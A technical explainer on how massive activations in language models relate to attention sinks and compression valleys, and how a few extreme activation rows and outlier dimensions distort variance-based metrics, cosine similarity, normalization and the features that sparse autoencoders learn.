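*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* argues that massive activations cause both attention sinks and compression valleys, which are stretches of middle layers where a text's vectors lie almost entirely along one direction. All three appear at the same depth and, in Pythia models, at the same point in training, around step 1,000 of 143,000.

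The main evidence comes from an intervention on Llama 3 8B, in which researchers removed only the first-layer MLP's contribution to the BOS vector. The norm of BOS then stayed within twice that of the other tokens, the compression did not occur, and the sink rate fell from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations build up in more than one stage, and only removing all the stages eliminated the compression completely.

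The link to compression follows from the mathematics of variance, which the next section covers, but the link to sinks is looser. Across models, layer-by-layer changes in the BOS norm had a correlation of −0.9 with the measure of spread and 0.58 with the sink rate. The intervention shows that Llama 3 8B, as trained, relies on massive activations for its sinks, but a different model could form sinks in some other way.

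*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tested this by training Llama-style models from scratch and changing one part of the design or training at a time:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each attention and MLP step | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
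| Normalization replaced by a function that limits each number separately | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6% | 186 |
| Training loss only from positions beyond 1,024 | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

With different normalization, the massive activations nearly disappeared while the sinks remained. Changing the training loss led to fewer sinks but an activation ten times larger. Neither change made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The gates let a head reduce its own output depending on the current token, which removes the need for a sink. With them, both the sinks and the massive activations almost vanished.

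These results are good evidence that neither phenomenon requires the other. They are less useful for predicting which real models have extreme rows. For example, Gemma 3 also has extra normalization after each step, yet the chat version of its 27B model has the largest activation in the measurements described earlier.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) offers a third account, in which sinks reduce the mixing of information among ordinary tokens and massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. The key experiment suppressed massive activations entirely and then removed the sink token's value vector, which brought the sinks back. This makes sense if massive activations serve to keep the sink's value vector harmless. Removing the vector would then have the same effect, because a head can safely attend to a token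 that adds nothing.

The same paper says that gates can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks, which seems to contradict the 6% in the table. The type of gate may explain the difference. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found a sink rate of 31% and a largest activation of only 316 with a single gate per token instead of one per head.

The unified account describes how standard trained models such as Llama 3 8B form their attention sinks, but the training experiments show that other designs can work without massive activations. Selecting rows of an activation dataset by high norm can therefore give different rows than selecting them by high attention. Kiya and colleagues' test with a repeated token showed that this can happen even in an ordinary model.

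### What happens without the signal?

In an affected model, PC1 mostly follows the massive activations, so researchers can test how much the model needs them by editing that one direction. Delisle and Tan did this at the middle layer of several models. They replaced each token's PC1 coefficient, which says how far its vector extends along PC1, with the average over all tokens. In a second version, they used the average for the token's position in the sequence. The table shows the prediction loss on Wikipedia text:

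| Model | Unedited | Overall average | Average for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 |

Replacing every token's coefficient with the overall average raised perplexity from about 13 to 100 in Llama and from about 13 to 4,600 in Qwen. Removing a random direction instead raised the loss by at most 0.013 in any model. Some of the damage may come from the ordinary tokens, because the extreme rows skew the average and leave those tokens with somewhat inaccurate coefficients.

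Substituting the average activation at each position repaired Llama completely. Its massive activations occur at BOS, which is always first and always has the same activation, so the average at that position equals the original value. The repair was almost perfect in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B but only partial in Qwen, where perplexity remained at about 85. Some of Qwen's extreme rows evidently occur later in the text, at positions that vary between documents. Averaging over documents then gives the tokens with extreme activations too small a value and other tokens at those positions too large a value.

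Removing the signal where it first arises can be even more harmful. When Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from the output of the second layer's MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, the loss rose to 10.9, compared with 11.8 for guessing at random from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same edit in the fourth layer raised the loss to 10.1. Restoring the original coefficient at the middle layer did not help in either model, presumably because the layers in between had already run without their sinks.

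The same edit made almost no difference in GPT-2 or the two Gemma 2 models. This makes sense for Gemma, because the values build up over many layers and no single MLP is decisive, but it is harder to explain for GPT-2, where the extreme value appears suddenly.

Although the models depend on this signal, it contains little information about the text. Delisle and Tan found that the PC1 coefficient alone explained at most 1.4% of the variation in how common the current token is in any model they tested, while the rest of the activation explained more than 90%. They also trained probes for sentiment, news topic and emotion on activations averaged over each text. Removing PC1 changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, and probes on PC1 alone reached 38% to 40%, not far above guessing.

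One apparent exception is probably an effect of position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the PC1 coefficient explained 32% of the variation in how surprising the next token was. But the coefficient mainly separates BOS from the other tokens, and the first word of a text is always hard to predict from BOS alone.

Leaving these rows out of a dataset for studying meaning therefore loses little. The model still depends on the signal while it runs, so recording activations with its usual input and filtering them afterwards is safer than removing BOS or editing the residual stream during recording.

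## How do a few extreme rows distort means, variances and similarity scores?

Variance is an average of squared distances, so a row fifty times as far from the mean as its neighbours counts 2,500 times as much. One extreme row per document can therefore account for nearly all the variance in an activation dataset, and any score that divides by this variance reflects ordinary tokens only weakly. Extreme rows also shift the mean. Cosine similarity is less sensitive to a few long rows, but outlier dimensions, which are large at every token, can distort it badly.

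### A dataset with two groups of rows

Suppose that a share $p$ of the rows sits at a distance $s$ from the others along one direction, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. Along that direction, the extreme rows are at $s$ and the ordinary rows at 0, so

$$\text{mean} = ps, \qquad \text{variance} = ps^2 - (ps)^2 = p(1-p)s^2$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose one row in 128 is extreme, as when every sequence has 128 tokens and starts with BOS. Let $s$ be 3,000, and let the variance in all other directions add up to 2,000. The mean then moves by about 23, and the variance along the extreme direction is about 69,800. That direction becomes PC1 and holds 97.2% of the total variance.

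If an SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly but leaves 25% of the other variance unexplained, its error is 500 out of a total of about 71,800, so it explains 99.3% of the variance. The same SAE would explain 75% if the dataset had no extreme rows.

| Share of extreme rows | Shift of the mean | PC1's share of variance | Reported variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 128 | 23.4 | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,024 | 2.9 | 81% | 95.4% |
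| 1 in 8,192 | 0.4 | 35% | 83.9% |

Longer sequences dilute the extreme rows, but slowly (a later section gives real measurements). In this example, one extreme row in 4,500 still supplies half of the variance, and even fewer are enough to determine the direction of PC1. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the strongest direction held only about 4% of the variance once they left out the first position. If the same were true here, one extreme row in about 110,000 would be enough to determine PC1's direction.

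Extreme rows also inflate the standard deviation that a researcher might use to find them. Along the extreme direction, their distance from the mean in standard deviations is

$$\frac{(1-p)s}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,s} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The distance $s$ between extreme and ordinary rows cancels out when an extreme row's deviation from the mean is divided by the standard deviation. If one row in 128 is extreme, it lies about 11 standard deviations from the mean, whether $s$ is 3,000 or 300,000. If a tenth of the rows were extreme, each would lie only 3 standard deviations away. The median norm barely changes in either case, so it is a better baseline for judging how extreme a row is.

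*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves a related result for the tokens of a single text, without subtracting the mean. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the BOS row, $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all other rows, and $c = M/R$. Let $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other rows align with BOS. The strongest direction then holds at least this share of the total squared length:

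$$\frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

In the illustration, $c$ is about 35, so the share is at least 97% even if no other row aligns with BOS. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the paper's bounds nearly equal the measured values.

This is why compression valleys appear together with massive activations. The paper measures compression by an entropy that is close to zero when one direction holds nearly all the squared length. In the intervention on Llama 3 8B described earlier, this entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. A compression valley is weak evidence about ordinary tokens, because one long row can make the entropy collapse while the other rows remain as varied as before.

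### How PC1 hides reconstruction error

Delisle and Tan studied the effect on SAEs in ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the middle layer of each model for 5 million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut each text entry at 128 tokens and kept the special tokens. For most models they trained five standard SAEs from different random starting points. They measured reconstruction in nine of the models on 200,000 tokens of separate text.

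Their main formula follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ has a part $e_1$ along PC1 and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it, so the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of $e$. If $V$ is the total variance and $w_1$ is PC1's share of it, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_1\|^2}{V} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_\perp\|^2}{V} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

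The second step holds because the variance along PC1 is $w_1 V$ and the rest is $(1-w_1)V$. When the SAE rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, the first term is close to zero, which leaves

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

In the trained SAEs, this approximation was accurate to within 0.2%. The table shows seven of the nine models:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Content variance unexplained | Content FVU divided by total FVU |
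|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia 70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 890 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs look the best by total variance explained, at 99.96%, but they leave 33.0% of the content variance unexplained (content FVU), more than in any other model. A dictionary containing only PC1 would explain 99.9% of the total variance in Qwen. The Gemma 2 9B SAEs look the worst by total variance explained but are in the middle by content FVU. Ranking SAEs by total variance explained, across models or across layers of one model, can therefore give the wrong order.

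Comparisons within a single dataset are safer because $w_1$ is the same for every SAE, but they make real differences look tiny. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan raised the number of active features per token from 32 to 128. The unexplained content variance fell from 18.3% to 11.3%, a large improvement, but total variance explained rose only from 99.2% to 99.5%.

The two-group model fits these data well. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of the rows had very large norms, and the reported errors imply a content variance of about 4,100. Solving the variance formula for $s$ gives about 3,000, which matches the extreme value in GPT-2's dimension 447. The same calculation for Qwen, where 1.9% of the rows had very large norms, gives an $s$ of about 15,000.

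It also explains why excluding the first position hardly helped in Qwen. The first position accounts for about 1.3% of the rows, since many text entries were shorter than 128 tokens. If all of these rows are extreme, extreme rows from later positions make up about 0.6% of the data. With an $s$ of 15,000, that is enough for PC1 to explain about 99.7% of the variance, the same share that Delisle and Tan measured after excluding the first position.

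Content FVU is clearly better than the usual score, but extreme rows still influence it because it removes only one direction and keeps the rows themselves in the average. In Qwen, the error outside PC1 averaged about 21,000 on the very large rows and 1,170 on the others. The very large rows accounted for about a quarter of the content error, though they made up less than 2% of the data. Reporting content FVU separately for ordinary rows would avoid this.

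Extreme rows also affect what SAEs learn, as the next section describes.

### What happens to cosine similarity?

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity gives each pair of rows a score between −1 and 1, regardless of the rows' norms. In the illustration with one extreme row in 128, only about 1.6% of random pairs contain an extreme row, so the average similarity barely changes. Extreme rows distort squared Euclidean distance far more. Its average over random pairs is twice the total variance, and more than 97% of that average comes from the few pairs that combine an extreme row with an ordinary one.

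Two extreme rows look almost identical by cosine similarity because the direction they share outweighs their other components. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured this in *All Bark and No Bite*, before the term "massive activation" was in use. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens in the first position had an average similarity above 0.99 to one another, compared with 0.623 for tokens at other positions.

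That second number is also high for unrelated words, and extreme first rows cannot explain it. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so Timkey and van Schijndel looked for the cause by measuring each dimension's contribution. They drew 500,000 random pairs from 85,000 Wikipedia tokens and calculated how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed to the average similarity in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In the later layers of all four models, between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the average. Three dimensions accounted for 97% of it in GPT-2's last layer, and one accounted for more than 99% in two layers of XLNet.

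A dimension that is large but constant would raise all the similarities without changing which pairs are more similar than others. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore ran a second test. They removed the top dimensions and checked how well the new similarities predicted the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the similarities without the top three dimensions explained only 23% of the variation in the originals. In XLNet's last layer, they explained only 3% after one dimension was removed. Rogue dimensions thus largely determined both the average similarity and which pairs looked similar.

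These dimensions mattered much less to the models' predictions. Setting them to zero near the end of GPT-2 or XLNet changed the predicted word probabilities very little. By contrast, many models need the middle-layer massive activations described earlier to work. The rogue dimensions also responded strongly to periods and to the first position, so the same dimension can contribute to both extreme rows and misleading similarities between ordinary rows.

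Extreme rows can also affect the similarity of ordinary rows indirectly, through the mean. Researchers often subtract the mean before comparing activations. If the extreme rows are part of that mean, the subtraction moves every ordinary row by $ps$ in the same direction, so all of them gain a common component. For two otherwise unrelated rows whose other variance is $r$, the expected cosine similarity becomes roughly

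$$\frac{(ps)^2}{(ps)^2 + r}$$

In the illustration, that is 0.22 instead of zero. In Qwen, $ps$ is about 280 and $r$ about 4,200, which gives 0.95.

There is good evidence for the Qwen figure, though it may seem implausible. Delisle and Tan also scored their SAEs only on tokens below a norm cutoff. On these tokens, total FVU was 1.4% and content FVU was 27.8%, which implies that about 95% of the squared distance from the mean still lay along PC1. The shift in the mean is enough to explain this. Anyone who drops extreme rows should therefore also recalculate the mean afterwards.

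### Normalization by average norm

Activation norms differ greatly between models and layers, so researchers often rescale a dataset before training an SAE. Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations by one fixed number, chosen so that the average squared norm was one. This let them reuse training settings, such as the strength of the sparsity penalty, across layers. They had already removed BOS, EOS and padding, which is important for this method.

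In the illustration, an ordinary row has a norm of about 45, assuming the ordinary rows average to zero. The root-mean-square norm is also 45 without the extreme rows, but 269 with them. Dividing by 269 makes the ordinary rows one-sixth as long as intended and their squared errors 1/36 as large. A sparsity penalty that counts active features, as in Gemma Scope, would then be 36 times stronger relative to the error on ordinary rows. A researcher could easily mistake the effect of this stronger penalty for a property of the layer.

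Other scaling methods are less sensitive to extreme rows. Some projects scale the data so that the average norm, rather than the average squared norm, reaches a target. The extreme rows raise the average norm only from 45 to 68, so scaling leaves ordinary rows about a third too short. The median norm would hardly change.

Scaling each row separately avoids the problem. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, notes that norms vary by position. Its recipe scales each input to a norm of $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions, and computes the reconstruction loss at that scale. Gao and colleagues mostly trained on activations taken after the model's own normalization step, and pointed out that this gives all vectors equal importance instead of weighting them by norm. The extreme rows remain in the data, but each has the same weight as any other row. In the illustration,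 they would supply less than 1% of the variance after this step.

Norms also matter inside the SAE, because its encoder scores each feature with an inner product, which grows with the row's norm. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest feature values across a whole batch of tokens rather than a fixed number per token. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) points out that high-norm rows can therefore account for a disproportionate share of the values kept, even if their directions match the features poorly.

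### Dimension-level outliers shift every row

Deleting extreme rows solves many of the problems above, but it doesn't fix a dimension that is large at every token. In the last layer of XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel found a dimension that averaged 180, while the other dimensions averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. That large average does not come from a small group of rows.

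Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the severity of such outliers by the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\sigma$ is the vector of each dimension's standard deviation. A $\gamma$ above one means that the rows' common offset is larger than their typical distance from the mean. Its square is the squared length of the mean divided by the total variance.

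In one of their examples, one dimension has a value of about 1,000 for every input, while the other dimensions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With 4,096 dimensions, $\|\sigma\|$ is about 64, so $\gamma$ is 15.6. The table compares this dataset with the earlier illustration, before and after deleting one row in 128. In the earlier illustration, the deleted rows are the extreme ones.

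| Dataset | Length of the mean | Total variance | $\gamma$ | Average cosine similarity of ordinary rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme rows, nothing deleted | 23 | 71,800 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Extreme rows deleted | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant dimension, nothing deleted | 1,000 | 4,095 | 15.6 | 0.996 |
| Constant dimension, 1 row in 128 deleted | 1,000 | 4,095 | 15.6 | 0.996 |

Deleting rows does not help in the second dataset, because every remaining row still has the value 1,000. Researchers have to subtract the offset instead, which a later section covers along with whitening.

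Constant dimensions and extreme rows also distort different statistics. A constant dimension adds nothing to the variance, so it doesn't affect PC1 or FVU, but it makes unrelated rows look nearly identical by cosine similarity. Extreme rows distort the variance, PC1 and FVU but have little effect on most cosine similarities. Both problems affect measures computed without subtracting the mean, such as the entropy used for compression valleys. In the bound given earlier, one very long row makes $c$ large and an offset shared by all rows makes $\alpha$ large, and either can bring the result close to one.

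Simon and colleagues found that $\gamma$ was below 1 at the middle layer of GPT-2, about 8 in the protein model ESM3 and about 15 in AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Severe cases were more common in the biology and vision models they tested than in the language models. In severe cases, the offset can prevent many SAE features from ever activating.

When a dataset contains both extreme rows and dimension-level outliers, the rows can hide the outliers because they increase $\sigma$ much more than $\mu$, which lowers $\gamma$. Adding the extreme rows of the first dataset to the second would cut $\gamma$ from 15.6 to about 3.7, although the ordinary rows would have the same offset. Simon and colleagues therefore normalize each row before they calculate $\gamma$. Normalization raised $\gamma$ by a median factor of 2.5 across the layers of GPT-2 but only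 1.1 in ESM3, whose tokens have similar norms. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, the factor reached 16.9 at one layer. Without normalization, that model's layers with the highest $\gamma$ tended to have the fewest inactive features, the opposite of the true relationship.

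## What do sparse autoencoders learn from the extreme rows?

An SAE trained on unfiltered activations uses some of its features to reconstruct the extreme rows. In many models these features are among the most important in the dictionary, yet they differ from one training run to the next. Separately, outlier dimensions, which affect every row, leave many features permanently inactive. Some features that fire on a large share of tokens reflect real signals in the model, so an odd firing pattern alone is no reason to discard a feature.

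### A feature for the first token

Gao and colleagues found the simplest case in 2024, when they inspected their GPT-2 SAEs and repeatedly saw the same three features. One marked the first token, where its activation had a narrow peak between 14.6 and 14.8. The other two were dense, meaning they fired on a large share of all tokens, with one responding to late positions in the context and the other to early ones.

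The narrow peak makes sense because GPT-2's first-position vectors are almost identical whatever the text. Normalization had removed the extreme length of these rows, but one row in 64 was still nearly the same vector, which is frequent enough to justify a separate feature.

A single feature like this does little harm because a researcher can recognize and ignore it. Without normalization, an SAE often learns dozens of features in its place, which are much harder to recognize.

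### How one direction turns into dozens of features

Delisle and Tan compared the dictionaries their SAEs learned from different random initializations. A feature that reflects something definite in the model should appear in every run. Most of the features that reconstructed PC1 did not appear in every run, although PC1 itself was the same direction each time.

TopK limits how many features can fire on a token, but not how strongly they fire. A single feature that points along PC1 can rebuild the PC1 component of an extreme row. A group of features that point only partly along PC1 can also do this if their components in other directions cancel out. Delisle and Tan call the features in such a group tiles.

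Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Let the first coordinate be PC1, let the second be any other direction, and let the extreme row be (3000, 0). One feature (1, 0) with an activation of 3,000 rebuilds the row exactly. Two features at 60 degrees on either side of PC1 do it just as well:

$$3000\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.87\end{pmatrix} + 3000\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-0.87\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3000\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

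Other angles also give zero error if each feature at angle $\theta$ has an activation of $3000/(2\cos\theta)$. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which also leaves countless choices for the second direction. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs can rebuild such a signal perfectly when the data contain nothing else. The random start determines which solution a run reaches. If two runs use 60-degree tiles with unrelated second directions, a tile from one run has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with a tile from the other.

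Cancellation also makes each tile look very important. Researchers often measure a feature's importance by setting its activation to zero and recording how much worse the model predicts text. In the example, removing one tile moves the row by 3,000, as far as removing both, and mostly along the second coordinate, which was zero in the original row. If the angle were 80 degrees, removing one tile would move the row by about 8,600, nearly three times as far as removing both.

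### The most important features are often the least stable

Delisle and Tan counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run's dictionary contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features picked at random. Qwen 2.5 7B and three Pythia models gave similar results.

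Each dictionary contained between 38 and 106 tiles. They made up about 1% of the active features, and at most 2.6% of them recurred. In GPT-2, the number of tiles stayed near 65 when the researchers halved or doubled the dictionary size, but fell to 35 when they halved the number of features allowed per token. This suggests that nearly all the features active on an extreme row are tiles. Direct counts support this. On tokens with very large norms in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active features pointed partly along PC1.

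On ordinary tokens, the count was about 3 in GPT-2 but 27 in Qwen. The skewed mean described earlier probably explains Qwen's high count, because it shifts the ordinary rows and the SAE has to reconstruct that shift too.

To test for cancellation, the researchers removed only the part of each top feature orthogonal to PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen and two of the Pythia models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. The PC1 part mattered more when they removed many features at once. In Qwen, removing a group of 141 features with high PC1 alignment raised the prediction loss by 7.7, and removing only their PC1 parts raised it by 6.1. The group evidently carries the signal that the model's attention sinks depend on, but removing a single feature does damage mostly by breaking the cancellation.

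This matters because researchers often start with the top of the importance ranking. In one test, a language model wrote a description of each of the 100 most important features, and a second model used the descriptions to predict where the features would fire. For GPT-2, the predictions scored 0.47 on these features and 0.75 on randomly chosen ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The gap was smaller when the two models swapped roles (0.67 against 0.71).

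The researchers also tested grammar by copying the values of five top-ranked features from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen, but it worked 65% of the time in Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia 1.4B, the success rate rose to 32% when PC1-aligned features were left out of the ranking.

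The Gemma 2 models are the clearest exception to the pattern. In the 2B and 9B versions, 87% and 92% of the 50 most important features recur, compared with 58% for the whole dictionary. PC1 explains less of the variance in these models than in the others. Llama 3.1 8B lies in between. It has 62 tiles that fire almost only at BOS, and just 3% of them recur, but they account for a smaller share of the total importance than such tiles do in the worst models.

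The result also depends on how researchers rank the features. Using the same GPT-2 dictionaries, Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the loss when they calculated importance, and the share of top features that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70%. In another version, they replaced each feature's activation with one of its other nonzero values instead of zero. Recurrence was then 83% in GPT-2 but only 28% in Pythia 1.4B. So zeroing features at a single position largely explains the low recurrence in GPT-2, but does not fully explain it in Pythia.

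Tiling does not explain why SAE features in general vary between runs, because only 44% to 68% of all features recurred even with PC1 removed from the training data.

### Does the type of SAE matter?

In the two-dimensional example, the two tiles have a total activation of 6,000 but a single aligned feature needs only 3,000, so a penalty on total activation should favour the aligned feature. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, and the share of top features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

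However, the penalty did not work quite as the simple example predicts. Partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50, and their total number rose from 65 to about 1,300, but most of them now recurred across runs. The penalty seems to have made all runs settle on similar partly aligned features instead of replacing them with one aligned feature.

Initializing the SAE with one feature along PC1 reduced the median number of tiles to one. But the unexplained content variance rose from 14.9% to 16.5%, and the number of active features fell by about a quarter. Real tiles may therefore also help reconstruct other parts of the activations, which the proof doesn't cover because it considers only an isolated signal.

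Delisle and Tan also compared five types of SAE. Gated SAEs, the only type not yet introduced, compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. The table shows the share of the 50 most important features that recurred. The ranking covered only the 1,500 strongest features, so some TopK figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 penalty |
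|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

Of the five designs, only the oldest, ReLU with an L1 penalty, gave stable top features in every model. It is also the only one that directly penalizes the activations used in the reconstruction. Results for the Gated design are erratic, partly because they depend on the exact strength of the penalty. In Pythia 6.9B, raising the penalty strength from 7 to 8 increased recurrence from 15% to 77%.

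Gated SAEs are also useful for testing the explanation, because their usual penalty doesn't affect the parameters that only set how strongly features fire. In GPT-2, penalizing the activations through those parameters raised recurrence from 11% to 89%, while applying the same penalty only through the rest of the encoder left it at 10%.

The problem is at least as bad in crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary for two sets of activations, such as two layers or two versions of a model. Delisle and Tan trained them on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia 1.4B, including one pair from different stages of training. Only 2% to 4% of the top 50 features recurred across runs, even when the two sets were identical. Scaling each set separately did not help. A researcher who uses a crosscoder to find out what training changed could therefore study features that another run would not produce.

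### Do long rows crowd out other features?

Tiles take up only about 1% of a dictionary, but *Size Doesn't Matter* claims that features responding mainly to a token's norm fill most of the dictionary. The claim builds on the earlier point that a larger norm raises a row's feature scores, which gives high-norm rows an advantage under BatchTopK.

Suppose an ordinary row has a norm of 45, an extreme row has a norm of 3,000, and every feature's weight vector $w_i$ has length one. A feature that matches the ordinary row perfectly scores 45, while a feature with a cosine similarity of only 0.02 to the extreme row scores 60 and is selected first. The extreme row can therefore activate hundreds of barely relevant features, leaving fewer slots for the other tokens.

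The experiments compared standard BatchTopK SAEs with versions that score features mostly by cosine similarity (a later section covers this remedy). Both kinds had 65,536 features and were trained on activations from 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3 8B. Both explained about 77% of the variance. Probes that used the single best feature for each of eight classification tasks averaged 67% accuracy with the standard SAEs and 81% with the cosine versions.

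The standard dictionary contained 55,789 features with no counterpart in the new one. The quarter of tokens with the largest norms accounted for 86% of these features' activations. Restricting both dictionaries to their shared features shrank the accuracy gap from 15 percentage points to 2. The standard SAE evidently lacked many features useful for these tasks.

The evidence that the 55,789 features only detect norm is weaker. Language models judged about 20% of the features in each dictionary interpretable, and according to the paper, the unmatched features may contain information that its eight tasks don't measure. On sentiment, the standard SAE did 3.5 points better.

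The role of the extreme rows is uncertain too. At the same layer of the Qwen3 8B base model, Delisle and Tan found that only 0.8% of rows had more than ten times the median norm, so a comparison of quarters groups the extreme rows with many that are only somewhat long. They also found that removing PC1 changed the average accuracy of probes on 20 SAE features by less than one point in every model they tested. This suggests that the somewhat long rows may cause much of the gap, although the two studies used different models and types of SAE.

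The ICML abstract of *Size Doesn't Matter* attributes the crowding to BatchTopK, whereas the full paper says BatchTopK only amplifies a flaw in the score. Its evidence is that the new score also raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points under ordinary TopK. But ordinary TopK selects a fixed number of features for each token separately, and a larger norm multiplies all of a token's feature scores equally, which leaves the same features selected. So the gain under TopK must have another source, such as differences in the length of the weight vectors $w_i$. Larger training errors on rows with large norms could be another, but correcting for them closed at most 7% of the gap in the main BatchTopK experiment. For extreme rows, the main concern is therefore that BatchTopK makes tokens share one allowance of active features.

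### Why some features never activate

Dimension-level outliers can stop features from firing at all. Simon and colleagues show that this happens before training begins. They split a feature's score into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the text. If the mean $\mu$ is long and $w_i$ points away from it, the first part can be so negative that the score is negative for every token. The feature then never fires, so training does not update its weights, and researchers call it dead.

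The share of dead features follows from the severity ratio $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$. An untrained SAE has random weight vectors of length one. Across features, the constant part then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The varying part has a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$ across tokens. Among 100,000 tokens, the largest upward swing is about $C = 4.26$ standard deviations. A feature is dead if its constant part lies further below zero than that, which happens with probability

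$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number of dimensions cancels out. With TopK, a feature must also be among the $k$ highest of all $n$ features on at least one token, so more features are dead:

$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

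For a dictionary of 8,192 features with 64 active at a time, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the formulas give these shares:

| $\gamma$ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 91% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| No upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

At a $\gamma$ of 1, the formula predicts that only one feature in 100,000 would never have a positive score. For AlphaFold3, which has a $\gamma$ of about 15, Simon and colleagues measured 98% dead features at the start of training, close to the formula's prediction. For ESM3, which has a $\gamma$ of about 8, they measured 83%, less than the formula predicts. Some ESM3 tokens are much further from the mean than a bell curve allows, which probably lets more features fire.

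The researchers then tested 454 model-layer combinations across language, vision, protein and genomics. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of features dead at the start was 0.82 for features that never had a positive score and 0.89 for those that never reached the top $k$. In artificial data where the researchers controlled $\gamma$ directly, the correlation was perfect.

Some dead features recover during training. In the artificial data, features that only missed the top $k$ mostly recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the dominant features became weaker. Features whose score was always negative could recover only as the SAE's offset $b$ slowly moved toward the mean. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps. Subtracting the mean before training prevents this kind of feature death.

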